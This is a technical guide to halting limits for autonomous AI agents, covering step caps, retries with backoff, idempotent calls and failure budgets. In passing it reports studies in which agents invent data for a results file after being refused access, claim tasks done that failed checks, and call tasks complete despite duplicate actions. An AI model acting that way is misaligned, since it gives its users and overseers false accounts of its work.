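# How to set halting limits for autonomous AI agents

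## Agent loops and the two ways a limit can be wrong

An autonomous AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes text, which may include a request for an action, such as running a command or opening a file. A surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then writes again. A task may take three rounds or three hundred, and the loop itself has no fixed number. A halting limit is a rule that determines when the loop stops without a person watching, such as after 100 rounds or five dollars of spending.

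Engineers call the surrounding program the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, nearly all of them for programming work, and defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. The harness therefore includes the limits, along with the loop, the tools and the other safety controls. A run is one agent's work on one task, from the first model call to the stop. A turn is one model call plus any actions it leads to.

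### One run, turn by turn

Suppose a shop's software has a failing test. A $100 basket with a 10% discount should cost $90, but the program returns $100. A developer asks an agent to fix it.

1. The harness sends the model the request and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call: run the test. The harness runs it and adds the output ("expected 90, got 100") to the conversation.
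2. The model asks to open the pricing file, and the harness returns its contents.
3. The model proposes a change to the line that leaves out the discount. The harness writes the change to disk.
4. The model asks for the test again. This time it passes.
5. The model writes that the bug is fixed and asks for no tool. The harness treats the missing tool call as the end of the run.

The stopping rule in turn 5 is common. OpenAI's *Running agents*, the guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, defines an output as final when it is text of the desired type and contains no tool calls. The toolkit also ends the loop by raising an error if a run exceeds its step cap, the maximum number of turns allowed.

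A limit's effect also depends on where the harness checks it. The code in Barbaste and colleagues shows that Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, checks its limits just before each model call. This check can't interrupt a command that hangs mid-turn, so a step cap alone doesn't bound how long a run lasts. It doesn't bound the number of actions either, because in many harnesses a single model reply can contain several tool calls.

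A model's report that it has finished is weak evidence that it has. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) covers 1,750 runs across 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found the task resolved in only 44% of them. Some harnesses guard against this. For example, Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, rejects a final answer if the agent has changed code without producing fresh evidence that the code works. Such guards make runs longer, so the limits matter more.

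### Runaway and false abort

In a variation of the example, the test fails because it needs a database that the agent cannot reach. The model keeps editing the pricing code and rerunning the test, but no edit to that file can make the test pass. This is a runaway, a run that continues to use resources with no real prospect of finishing its task.

Suppose instead that the discount bug is real but spread over four files, and that the agent would fix it on turn 14. A cap of 10 turns stops the run before the fix. This is a false abort, which means that the limit stopped a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The developer has paid for ten turns and is left with a half-edited program.

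At turn 10 the two transcripts may look much the same, each with several edits and several failing tests. This similarity causes most of the difficulty in setting limits.

| | The limit stops the run | The limit lets the run go on |
|---|---|---|
| The run would have succeeded | False abort | Finished task |
| The run would never have succeeded | Correct stop | Runaway |

The trade-off between the two errors is easiest to see with a step cap. Let *T* be the number of turns a run would need to succeed, with *T* infinite if it never would, and let *N* be the cap. The harness commits a false abort whenever *T* is finite but larger than *N*. When *T* is infinite, stopping the run is correct, but the run still wastes *N* turns first. Lowering *N* reduces that waste but can only add false aborts, and raising *N* does the reverse.

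Suppose that 30 of 100 runs are hopeless. Of the other 70, 40 would succeed within 10 turns, 20 more by turn 30, 8 more by turn 100, and the last 2 after that. A cap of 10 turns wastes 300 turns on the hopeless runs and aborts 30 runs that would have succeeded. A cap of 30 wastes 900 turns and causes 10 false aborts, and a cap of 100 wastes 3,000 turns and causes 2. The best cap depends on what a turn costs and what a finished task is worth, and the later section on the value of another step derives it from those quantities.

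The same argument applies to any limit with an adjustable threshold, whether it counts failures, minutes or dollars. Lowering the threshold stops each run at the same point or earlier, so it can't save a run that the higher threshold would have aborted. Reducing both errors at once requires better information about the run, such as whether the last ten turns changed anything.

Framework makers know that a limit can fire for either reason. LangGraph, a toolkit in which developers lay out an agent's steps as a graph, raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of steps. LangChain writes in its help page for the error, *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, that the usual cause is an infinite loop. Complex graphs may also reach the default limit naturally, and LangChain advises raising it for those. Narrative, a data company whose platform runs agents, describes its own cap as a safety net against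 runaway tool loops and a cost ceiling, and lists a cap set too low as one possible cause of the resulting error. A developer who gets one of these errors therefore still has to find out which cell of the table the run belongs in.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program will ever stop on a given input. The same result applies to an agent that can write and run arbitrary code, so there is no general way to tell before a run starts whether it will end. In practice, people set limits and accept some errors.

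The limits come in several kinds:

- A retry limit caps how many times the harness attempts one failed call again.
- A failure budget caps the failures that a whole run, or a group of runs, may have.
- A timeout caps how long the harness waits for one call or one run.
- A step cap bounds the number of model turns in a run.
- A progress test stops a run that repeats itself or no longer gets closer to its goal.
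- A stopping rule ends a run when its estimated chance of success no longer justifies the cost of going on.
- A spending ceiling stops further work once the money, the time or the tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) reach a set amount.

A well-run system uses more than one of these limits because each misses some failures. A step cap won't stop a hanging command, a timeout doesn't account for the price of the model, and a retry limit on single calls won't stop an agent that makes a slightly different useless call every turn. The section on spending ceilings describes real incidents that show what a missing limit can cost.

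### The defaults that frameworks ship

Many developers never choose a limit and use the framework's default instead. These defaults vary greatly, as the table shows for six widely used systems. The figures for five of them come from Barbaste and colleagues, who read the code of releases current in July 2026. The figure for OpenAI's toolkit comes from a copy of the function's documentation for version 0.6.0, made in late 2025 by Tessl, a company that publishes reference material on software packages.

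| System | Default cap on the loop | Default response to repeated failure or repetition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 100 turns per session | Aborts after five identical tool calls | Barbaste and colleagues |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | 90 iterations per user request | Warns after two identical failures; a hard stop after eight exists but ships switched off | Barbaste and colleagues |
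| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns | No default count given | Tessl |
| Aider | No tool-call loop to cap | Three rounds of correction after failed checks or tests | Barbaste and colleagues |
| OpenCode | None | Asks the user after three identical tool calls in a row | Barbaste and colleagues |
| Pi | None | Retries errors that match a list of transient ones; no detection of stuck runs | Barbaste and colleagues |

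The units aren't quite comparable, because Gemini CLI counts turns per session and Hermes counts them per user request. Hermes also doesn't count iterations in which the agent runs code through one particular tool, so its limit of 90 can allow well over 90 model calls. Even so, the step caps range from 10 to none for products that do broadly similar work. Only one of the defaults would stop an agent before it fixed the discount bug, which needed 14 turns.

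The documentation gives no basis for any of these numbers. OpenAI's guide explains what happens when a run exceeds the cap but not how to choose it. LangChain's help page shows how to raise the limit to 1,000 but gives no reason for that figure. Barbaste and colleagues report the defaults without explaining how any of them were derived. Pi's developers give the clearest reasoning, documenting the absence of a cap as a deliberate refusal, but their argument is about design philosophy and isn't supported by measurements.

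The same goes for tools built to contain costs. LiteLLM is a gateway between agents and model providers, and its *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes optional caps on the number of model calls and the dollars spent in one session. Its worked example uses 25 calls and $5. Those values are illustrations, though users might copy them into production. The counters behind both caps expire after an hour by default, so they may not cover all of a run that lasts several hours.

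Jarmak's monograph ends with a table of starting values for a new system, which its caption describes as "author defaults, not transferred effect estimates". Every number in the table above is probably best read the same way, as someone's reasonable guess for the models and tasks they were working with.

### Why a fixed number goes stale

Those models and tasks have changed quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the change with a measure it calls the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the agent on the same task six times, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

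*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

*p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half.

In March 2025 the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 they were succeeding half the time on tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours, according to METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year.

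So an unchanged step cap can start to cause different errors as models improve. Suppose a team set a cap of 100 turns in early 2025 because runs that got that far almost never succeeded. A newer model that can keep a day-long task on course may be making steady progress at turn 100, when the cap aborts it. On easy tasks, the same cap can become too loose. If a newer model fixes the discount bug in 4 turns where an older one took 12, a run still going at turn 40 is a much stronger sign of trouble than it used to be.

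This doesn't justify multiplying a cap by 27, however, because METR states that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. METR doesn't report exact running times because they vary so much with the provider and the setup, and there is no published rate for converting human hours into turns.

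The horizons are also less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the scale itself. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI than 2-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

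A larger objection is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, which most office tasks lack. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If gaps of that size are typical, a team that loosened its caps to match the headline horizon would mostly be paying for runaways. The benchmark is a good reason to re-examine a cap every few months, but the new value has to come from the team's own runs.

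METR sets a token limit and a time limit for each of its runs, and its staff check afterwards whether the model had enough tokens, because a false abort would look like a lack of ability. METR also found that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A cap based on the average for tasks of that length would be too tight for some of the tasks the agent can always do, and the agent would still use up the whole cap on the tasks it never finishes.

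## Retry limits: how many attempts one failed call deserves

The smallest stopping decision in a run is whether to retry a single failed call. When an agent requests a web page and the server returns an error, the harness has to either repeat the request or give up on it. Some products count only retries and others count all attempts, which makes off-by-one mistakes easy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, retries up to ten times, so one call can go out eleven times. AWS's *Retry behavior*, the documentation for the software kits that programs use to call Amazon's cloud services, gives a default of three attempts, which means one initial request and two retries. From here on, the number of attempts includes the first one.

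### Transient and permanent faults

Repeating a failed call may work if the fault is transient, such as a dropped connection or an overloaded server, but not if it is permanent, such as a wrong password. The status codes of HTTP, the protocol that web services use, roughly separate the two kinds of fault. Codes in the 500s indicate a problem at the server, which may pass, while codes in the 400s indicate a problem with the request, which will usually fail again if the client sends it unchanged. The main exception is 429, which means the client has sent too many requests and should slow down.

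The division is only rough, so AWS's kits check the more specific error code before the status. They return a 400 labelled "ValidationException" to the program at once, but they retry a 400 labelled "RequestTimeout". Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* adds that a client error can turn into a success a moment later in systems where a change takes time to spread between servers. A program might create a record, look it up on another server and get "not found" for a second or two.

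An agent needs a finer classification than an ordinary program does, because the model can change the call. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, use four kinds of error:

| Kind | Example | Right next action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | Dropped connection, rate limit | Repeat the same call, if repeating it is safe |
| Fixable | An edit request with an empty search string | Call again with the value corrected |
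| Unrecoverable | Permission denied | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | Missing file, command that exits with an error | Depends on the context |

Only transient errors justify a retry in the strict sense of repeating an identical call, because fixable and unrecoverable errors will both recur.

Some faults produce no error. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built a benchmark of 270 simulated tools and made some of them return well-formed but wrong results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when nothing went wrong and 49% when a tool failed once with a visible error. It completed about 6% when a tool returned a single wrong result with no error. A warning in the prompt that tools might fail raised this to 28%. A retry limit doesn't help in these cases because the harness has no error to count.

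### The chance that one more attempt works

Suppose an error message doesn't reveal whether the fault is permanent. Let *q* be the share of faults that are permanent, measured before the first attempt, and let *p* be the chance that a transient fault makes any one attempt fail. A permanent fault always produces *k* failures in *k* attempts. A transient one does so with probability *p*^*k*, if the attempts are independent. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the fault is permanent after *k* failures:

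P(permanent) = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) *p*^*k*)

The next attempt can succeed only if the fault is transient, and then it does so with chance 1 − *p*. Its overall chance of success, *s*, is therefore:

*s* = (1 − *p*) × (1 − P(permanent))

With *q* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.2, the numbers fall quickly:

| Failures so far | Chance that the fault is permanent | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
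| 1 | 36% | 51% |
| 2 | 74% | 21% |
| 3 | 93% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 98.6% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.2% |

Another attempt is worth making while *s* times the value of success exceeds the cost of the attempt. Since *s* only falls, if the next attempt isn't worth its cost, no later one will be, so the harness needs to evaluate only the next attempt. If success is worth 10 times the cost of an attempt, the harness should continue while *s* is above 10%, which gives three attempts. If success is worth 100 times the cost, the threshold is 1% and the limit is five attempts. The tenfold increase in value adds only two attempts because, after the first few failures, each further failure cuts *s* to about a fifth of its previous value.

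The limit is more sensitive to the faults themselves, as the same calculation shows for other values of *q* and *p*:

| Permanent share, *q* | Failure chance of a transient fault, *p* | Attempts if success is worth 10 | Attempts if success is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |

A service that fails half the time should get about twice as many attempts as one that fails a fifth of the time. Good error classification also justifies a higher limit. If the harness first removes obviously permanent errors, so that *q* falls from 0.1 to 0.01, most of the remaining failed calls are worth retrying.

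A team can read *s* directly from its logs without estimating *q* and *p* separately. It is the share of calls that succeeded on the next attempt after failing *k* times. The logs contain no attempts beyond the current limit, so if the limit is four, the team has to allow a fifth attempt on a sample of calls to measure its value.

Retries vary widely in the resources and time they take. A network client can repeat a rejected request using almost no resources, while a retry that the model initiates needs another model call with the whole conversation as input. Klymenko (2026), in *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks*, tested two Java toolkits, Spring AI and LangChain4j, against a simulated model provider. When the provider never answered, Spring AI with its default settings made four attempts of 60 seconds each, and the application waited 243 seconds for an error.

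### Waiting out an outage

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, as does a formula that engineers often use to justify retries. Ghadge (2024), in *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems*, gives it as 1 − (1 − *a*)^(*n* + 1), where *a* is the share of single attempts that succeed and *n* is the number of retries. With one retry, a 99% success rate becomes 99.99%. This holds if failures are random, but if they come from outages that last several minutes, a retry one second later falls within the same outage and barely improves the success rate.

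Dependence between failures also weakens the evidence that a fault is permanent. After five failures, the formula gives a 99.7% probability that it is. But if all five occurred within two seconds during a single outage, they amount to roughly one observation, and the probability should still be about 36%. A harness that retries immediately can therefore reach its retry limit on a fault that would have cleared within a minute.

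The standard remedy is exponential backoff, which means waiting about twice as long before each new attempt. AWS's kits compute the wait as:

wait = random(0, 1) × min(20 seconds, *base* × 2^*r*)

Here *r* is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second, and so on. The base is 50 milliseconds for most transient errors and one second when the service rejects a request for exceeding a rate limit. If a thousand clients fail at the same moment, the random factor, called jitter, spreads their first retries across the whole 50 milliseconds so that they don't all return at once.

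The retry limit and the backoff together determine the longest outage that a call can survive. Ignoring the time that the attempts take, *n* doubling waits total at most *base* × (2^*n* − 1). Ten waits that start at one second total at most 1,023 seconds, or about 17 minutes. With AWS's 20-second cap on each wait, the same ten total at most 131 seconds. With AWS's default of two retries, the waits after an ordinary transient error total at most 150 milliseconds, which is long enough to outlast a brief network fault but not a server restart.

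These totals are upper bounds because jitter shortens the waits, on average by half under AWS's formula. Klymenko uses a variant that adjusts the randomness:

wait = min(*cap*, *base* × 2^*r*) × (1 − *j* + *j* × random(0, 1))

Setting *j* to 1 gives AWS's version. Setting it to 0.5, as in Klymenko's tests, guarantees at least half of the full wait. Suppose a database takes 30 seconds to restart. With *j* = 0.5, five waits that double from one second total at most 31 seconds but could total as little as 15.5. Six waits total at least 31.5 seconds, which is enough to cover the restart.

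Servers sometimes specify how long to wait in a response field called "Retry-After". Klymenko's rule is to wait exactly that long, or to give up if the delay exceeds the client's own maximum, because retrying sooner only gets another refusal. LangChain4j broke this rule in the tests by retrying after about half a second when the response specified three seconds. AWS's kits compromise when handling their own version of the field, waiting at least the computed backoff and at most five seconds more.

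Backoff has less effect on a long overload. Brooker argues in *What is Backoff For?* that it reduces the load during a long overload only if each client holds back its other work while it waits. Otherwise, it only delays the same work. A single agent that waits for its call meets this condition, but a scheduler that keeps launching new agents does not. The section on retry storms covers how such a scheduler affects the service.

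### Which layer should retry

An agent's call usually passes through several programs, and each may have its own retry loop. Suppose a database is down. The network client tries three times and reports a failure. The tool's wrapper also has a limit of three, so it runs the client two more times. The model then gets an error and calls the tool again, up to three times in all. Nobody chose a limit of 27, but the database receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls because the limits multiply.

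Retries also multiply across layers in ordinary software. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives an example in which three layers making four attempts each produce 64 attempts on a database, and Amazon describes five layers with three tries each producing 243 times the load. Ghadge points out that backoff and jitter within each layer don't solve this, because each layer handles its retries separately. Google advises against retrying at several levels, and Amazon usually retries at a single point.

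An agent should usually retry failed calls in the network client or the tool wrapper, whichever is the lowest layer that can determine both the type of fault and whether repeating the call is safe. The network client receives the status code and any requested delay, and it can retry without another model call. Errors that can only be fixed by making a different call should go to the model.

Small models are also bad at deciding whether to retry. Woo and colleagues tested six open models by leaving transient errors in the tool's output, as most harnesses do. Five of the models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. In another experiment, with only six tasks per model, a coding agent needed data from a service that refused it access. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the agent made 7.7 requests on average and wrote a results file with invented data in a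 third of the runs. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it made 3.8 requests on average and invented data in half of the runs. When the software serving the model added a note that retrying could not help, the agent made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs.

The strongest models do much better. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models on tasks such as billing customers and sending emails through simulated services. When a request had failed without running, the agents checked, repeated it and completed the task in 99% of trials. These models seem capable of deciding when to retry, so the reasons to retry in a lower layer instead are cost and the multiplication of attempts.

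Moving retries to one layer means disabling them elsewhere. Klymenko built a component that sits beneath the Java toolkits, set the toolkits' own retries to zero and raised their timeouts so that they couldn't interrupt it. The component retries only if every one of these conditions holds:

- The fault is of a transient kind.
- The application hasn't yet received any part of the response.
- The number of attempts is below the limit.
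- Any delay that the provider requested is within the client's maximum.
- The time already spent, the next wait and the next attempt's timeout fit within the call's total time budget.

With the component installed, both toolkits met 90 of 91 applicable checks on how they handled failures. With their default settings, LangChain4j met 47 of 77 and Spring AI met 72 of 77.

### Calls that must not run twice

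So far we have assumed that a failed call did nothing, but a call that times out may have taken effect. If an agent orders a $50 part and the network loses the reply, the shop may have charged the card, and a retry could order a second part. An action is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Reading a file is idempotent, and so is setting a price to $90, but placing an order generally isn't.

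A service can make an order safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result and doesn't act again. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, turn this into a rule for retries after a timeout. A retry is justified if a valid key protects the same operation, or if the evidence proves that the original request has had no effect and never will. A lookup that finds nothing is not enough, because the request may still be on its way or the lookup may be out of date. Their table of outcomes, in shortened form, gives the number of orders that each choice would leave:

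| Next action | Original never ran | Original still on its way | Original ran, lookup out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait and leave it unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Instead of using a key, an agent can check whether the intended result already exists before it retries an action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper that does this automatically. Li's experiments support checking in one common case, where the service has acted but its reply is lost. The frontier models usually checked first in that case and duplicated the action in just 0.5% of trials, but they duplicated it in 56% when the request was still in transit.

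Li proves that better checking can't close this gap. Suppose a request either never runs or runs late. Until the late request arrives, every check gives the same result in both cases. A policy that completes the task in the first case must resend the request at some point, and if the original arrives after that point in the second case, the action is duplicated. Waiting helps only if the service has a known maximum delay. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to exactly one action in 99% of trials. When the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait did so in only 84%. Offering an idempotency key on every write, without any such wait, cut duplicates across the wider set of faults from 28% to 4%.

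These results are evidence against the common design in which a network client silently retries everything. In Li's tests, up to three hidden retries of timeouts, server errors and rate-limit responses cut the share of trials in which each action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the client repeated the write before the model could check anything. Retrying only after 429 and 503 responses, which in these tests meant that the service had refused the request, did not cause this drop. So for a write without a key, the automatic retry limit after a timeout should be zero. Duplicates are also easy to miss, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the trials in Li's main experiment that produced one.

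### Claude Code's rules

Anthropic's error guide for Claude Code has unusually detailed retry rules, mostly for calls from the harness to the model. It also includes what many of these rules replaced.

| Failure | Current response | Earlier response |
|---|---|---|
| Server error, overload or timeout before any output | Up to ten retries with exponential backoff | No change noted |
| Invalid security certificate | No retry | Retried up to the full limit |
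| Input plus the space reserved for output exceeds the model's limit | Retries with less space for output; shortens the conversation if that can't work | Could resend requests that still didn't fit until the retries ran out |
| Expired Google Cloud credential | Discards the stored credential and retries up to twice | Retried up to the full limit |
| Denial by the organisation's policy check | No retry | Could resend the request, even to another model |
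| Response announces a tool call but contains none | Asks for the missing call up to twice | Asked once |
| Server error after the model has completed a tool call | Keeps the completed output, runs the finished tool calls and continues | Discarded the output and reported an error |

Most of the earlier rules in the table wasted attempts on failures that retrying couldn't fix. The current rules match the kinds of failure described above fairly closely. An invalid certificate is unrecoverable, so the user hears about it after the first attempt. An oversized request is fixable, so the harness changes it before resending it. The rule for completed tool calls addresses duplication, because resending the request could execute the same actions twice.

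Some revisions increased the number of retries. Claude Code now asks twice for a missing tool call instead of once, and it retries some server errors that used to end the turn. The status code alone doesn't always determine whether to retry. Claude Code retries a temporary 429, but not a 429 from a company gateway that has reached its spending limit, because the limit will still apply a few seconds later.

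Ten retries would be hard to justify with the probability formula alone. With *q* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.2, the tenth has less than a one-in-a-million chance of success. They are useful because the waits between them let a run survive an outage that lasts minutes. Some AWS development kits used to allow up to ten attempts for DynamoDB, its database service, but AWS announced in 2026 that the new defaults would be four for DynamoDB and three for most other services. The limits probably differ because a web application can report an error to its user within a second, while a coding agent that gives up may interrupt an hour of work.

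### When the model rewords the call

These counters all depend on the harness recognising a repeated call. In an agent, the model often decides to retry as part of its reasoning, where no loop counter exists. In *Bounded retries for agent tool calls*, O'Connor describes an agent that repeated a failing call a few hundred times in a minute. O'Connor's team capped each call at two attempts and enforced the cap outside the model. When a call reaches the cap, the harness sends the model a message not to retry it and to try another approach or ask for help. Bad incidents involving such loops fell from a handful a month to almost none, though other changes may have contributed. O'Connor considers the message more important than the cap, which fits Woo and colleagues' results with their note.

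The weak point of a retry limit is the definition of "the same call". O'Connor's published code takes the attempt number as an input and doesn't specify how to count attempts. If the harness compares exact arguments, the model can start a new count by adding an option to a command or rephrasing a search. Five wordings with three attempts each add up to 15 calls from the model. If the tool wrapper and the network client also try each call they receive three times, the service receives 135 requests.

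Retries can also create duplicates when the agent changes the idempotency key. When every write accepted a key, Li found no duplicates among 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key. In two other cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. Liu and colleagues found that wording alone can cause an agent to use the wrong key. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, retried with the correct key in 10 of 40 trials when the prompt also listed an invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". Two related models, Sol and Terra, made no mistakes under either label.

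Li suggests that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any new key the model supplies. A retry counter can work similarly, by grouping failures by tool, target (such as a website or file) and kind of error. Three permission refusals from one website would then exhaust a limit of three, however the model phrased its requests.

However, a broader count can cause false aborts. An agent should respond to a fixable error by changing the call, and its first correction may contain another mistake. In the discount example from the previous section, the agent reruns the same test after every edit. The command and the failure look identical each time, but the code under test has changed. The count should therefore restart when the agent changes something the call depends on. The broad version is safest for errors that no rewording can fix, such as refused permission. A limit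 on single calls still won't stop a model that also switches to a new target after each failure, so the run as a whole needs its own limit on failures.

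## Failure budgets: how many failures a whole run can absorb

A failure budget limits the number of failed calls across a whole run or a group of runs. A call counts as one failure if it still hasn't worked after its last permitted retry. The budget can stop an agent that moves from one dead website to the next without ever exceeding a retry limit.

### Four ways to count

The budget can take four forms, which behave very differently:

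- A total count stops the run at its *B*th failure, however far apart the failures are.
- A consecutive count stops the run when the last *k* calls have all failed. Any success resets it to zero.
- A time-window count stops the run when more than *R* failures have occurred in the last *T* seconds.
- A share stops the run when at least a given fraction of its last *m* calls have failed.

The agent from the first section, whose test needs an unreachable database, keeps editing a file successfully and then running the test, which fails. After 20 calls at 15 seconds each, it has failed 10 times, or on half of its calls. That is only about two failures a minute, and never two in a row. A total budget of ten failures or a failure share of one half would stop this run, but a limit on consecutive failures would never stop it, even with *k* set to two.

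A limit on the share of failed calls should count only recent calls, because a share of all calls since the start is too sensitive early in a run and too slow to change later. If the first call fails, the share is already 100%. After 400 calls with 40 failures, an outage would have to cause another 320 failures in a row before the share reached 50%.

### Limits in Erlang and Kubernetes

Ordinary software has long used both the time window and the total count. Programs in Erlang, a language Ericsson developed for telephone switches, consist of many small processes, and a supervisor restarts any that crash. Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour* defines a limit on these restarts, called the restart intensity. If more than *R* restarts occur within *T* seconds, the supervisor shuts down all of its processes and then itself, and the supervisor above it has to respond. By default *R* is 1 and *T*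 is 5, so a second restart within five seconds triggers the shutdown.

*R* sets the largest burst of crashes the supervisor tolerates, and *R*/*T* sets the rate it tolerates indefinitely. Five restarts in 30 seconds and one restart in 6 seconds allow the same long-run rate, but under the second limit, two crashes close together shut the supervisor down. If the limit is ten restarts per second, a process could crash ten times a second forever and fill the logs. A very long window counts unrelated crashes together. If the limit is five restarts per hour, one unrelated crash 50 minutes after a burst of five shuts the supervisor down. Erlang/OTP recommends a window of five or ten minutes instead. Nested supervisors multiply their limits, just as nested retry loops do, so two levels that each allow 10 restarts allow about 100.

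An agent can't use Erlang's default unchanged. If its calls take ten seconds each, they could all fail without two failures falling within five seconds. A window measured in seconds also makes quick failures reach the limit sooner than slow ones. A refused connection fails in milliseconds, so an agent can collect several within seconds, while five calls that each time out after a minute take five minutes to fail. For agents, a window measured in calls is usually easier to set.

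Kubernetes, a system for running programs on clusters of machines, limits the total number of failures in a batch task, which it calls a Job. In the version 1.36 documentation, a Job's backoff limit defaults to six retries. The delays before them start at 10 seconds and double up to a maximum of six minutes, so an outage has at least ten and a half minutes to clear before the last retry.

A failure budget of six is reasonable for one program that keeps crashing, but not for a Job with hundreds of separate parts. Kubernetes (2025) describes a Job that runs several suites of software tests, where one suite that fails quickly can use up the whole Job's budget and prevent the others from running. The remedy is to set a separate limit for each part and cap the number of parts that may fail. In the documentation's example, a Job has ten parts, one retry for each and a cap of five failed parts.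 The five even-numbered parts each fail twice, but all ten parts run and the odd-numbered ones succeed, because the number of failed parts never exceeds five.

A batch of agent runs has the same structure. If 100 agents work through 100 support tickets, one stuck agent shouldn't stop the other 99, so each run needs its own budget. A cap on failed runs then stops the batch when a shared problem, such as an expired password, makes many runs fail.

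Kubernetes also lets the user decide which failures count. A rule can end the Job at once when the program exits with a code that indicates a software bug, or leave a failure uncounted when the cluster removed the pod. An agent harness needs similar rules. It could end the run immediately if the agent is denied access to an essential service, but not count a rate limit that clears after a wait, as long as some other limit bounds the waiting. Failing tests are harder to classify, because the command that runs them returns an error code even though they are a normal part of debugging. A harness that counts every such code will record far more failures than one that counts only broken tools, so it needs a larger budget.

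### False aborts in a healthy run

Suppose a run makes *n* = 500 calls, each call fails independently with probability *p* = 0.1, and the agent works around every failure and finishes its task. Any stop before the end is then a false abort.

For a consecutive count, the question is how often *k* failures in a row occur by chance. Such a streak begins either at the first call or just after a success, so the expected number of streaks that reach length *k* is:

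*E* = *p*^*k* × (1 + (*n* − *k*)(1 − *p*))

When streaks of *k* failures are rare, the chance of at least one is close to 1 − e^(−*E*), where *E* is the expected number of streaks. For *k* = 3, *E* is 0.448 and the chance is 36%. For *k* = 4 the chance is about 4%, and for *k* = 5 about 0.45%. More than a third of healthy runs of this length therefore contain three failures in a row, even though such a streak looks alarming to someone watching.

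A limit of ten total failures does much worse. The run averages 50 failures, and the tenth usually comes around call 100, so the rule halts nearly every healthy run. The same rule would halt only 0.5% of healthy 40-call runs, which average four failures. A team that tuned the limit on short tasks would therefore see almost no false aborts until it gave the agent longer tasks.

The table compares several rules. The last two columns show how many calls a hopeless run makes before each rule stops it.

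| Rule | False aborts, 40 calls | False aborts, 500 calls | Every call fails | Every second call fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 failures in total | 0.5% | Nearly 100% | 10 | 20 |
| 67 failures in total | None | 0.9% | 67 | 134 |
| 3 failures in a row | 3.4% | 36% | 3 | Never |
| 5 failures in a row | 0.03% | 0.45% | 5 | Never |
| 10 failures in the last 20 calls | Under 0.02% | Under 0.4% | 10 | 20 |

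Only the total count has to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the run. To keep false aborts below 1%, it must be 67 for 500 calls and about 550 for 5,000. A budget that large reacts slowly, because a complete outage at the start of the run could cause hundreds of failures before the harness stopped. The consecutive count needs only a small increase. For a false-abort rate *ε*, the required streak is about:

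*k* = log(*n*(1 − *p*) / *ε*) / log(1 / *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.01, this rounds up to five for 500 calls and six for 5,000. Limits on failures within a recent window, whether measured in calls or seconds, behave similarly. A longer run is more likely to reach the limit by chance in some window, but a slightly higher threshold compensates.

The failure rate matters more than the length of the run. If 30% of calls fail, a healthy run of 500 calls needs a limit of nine consecutive failures rather than five.

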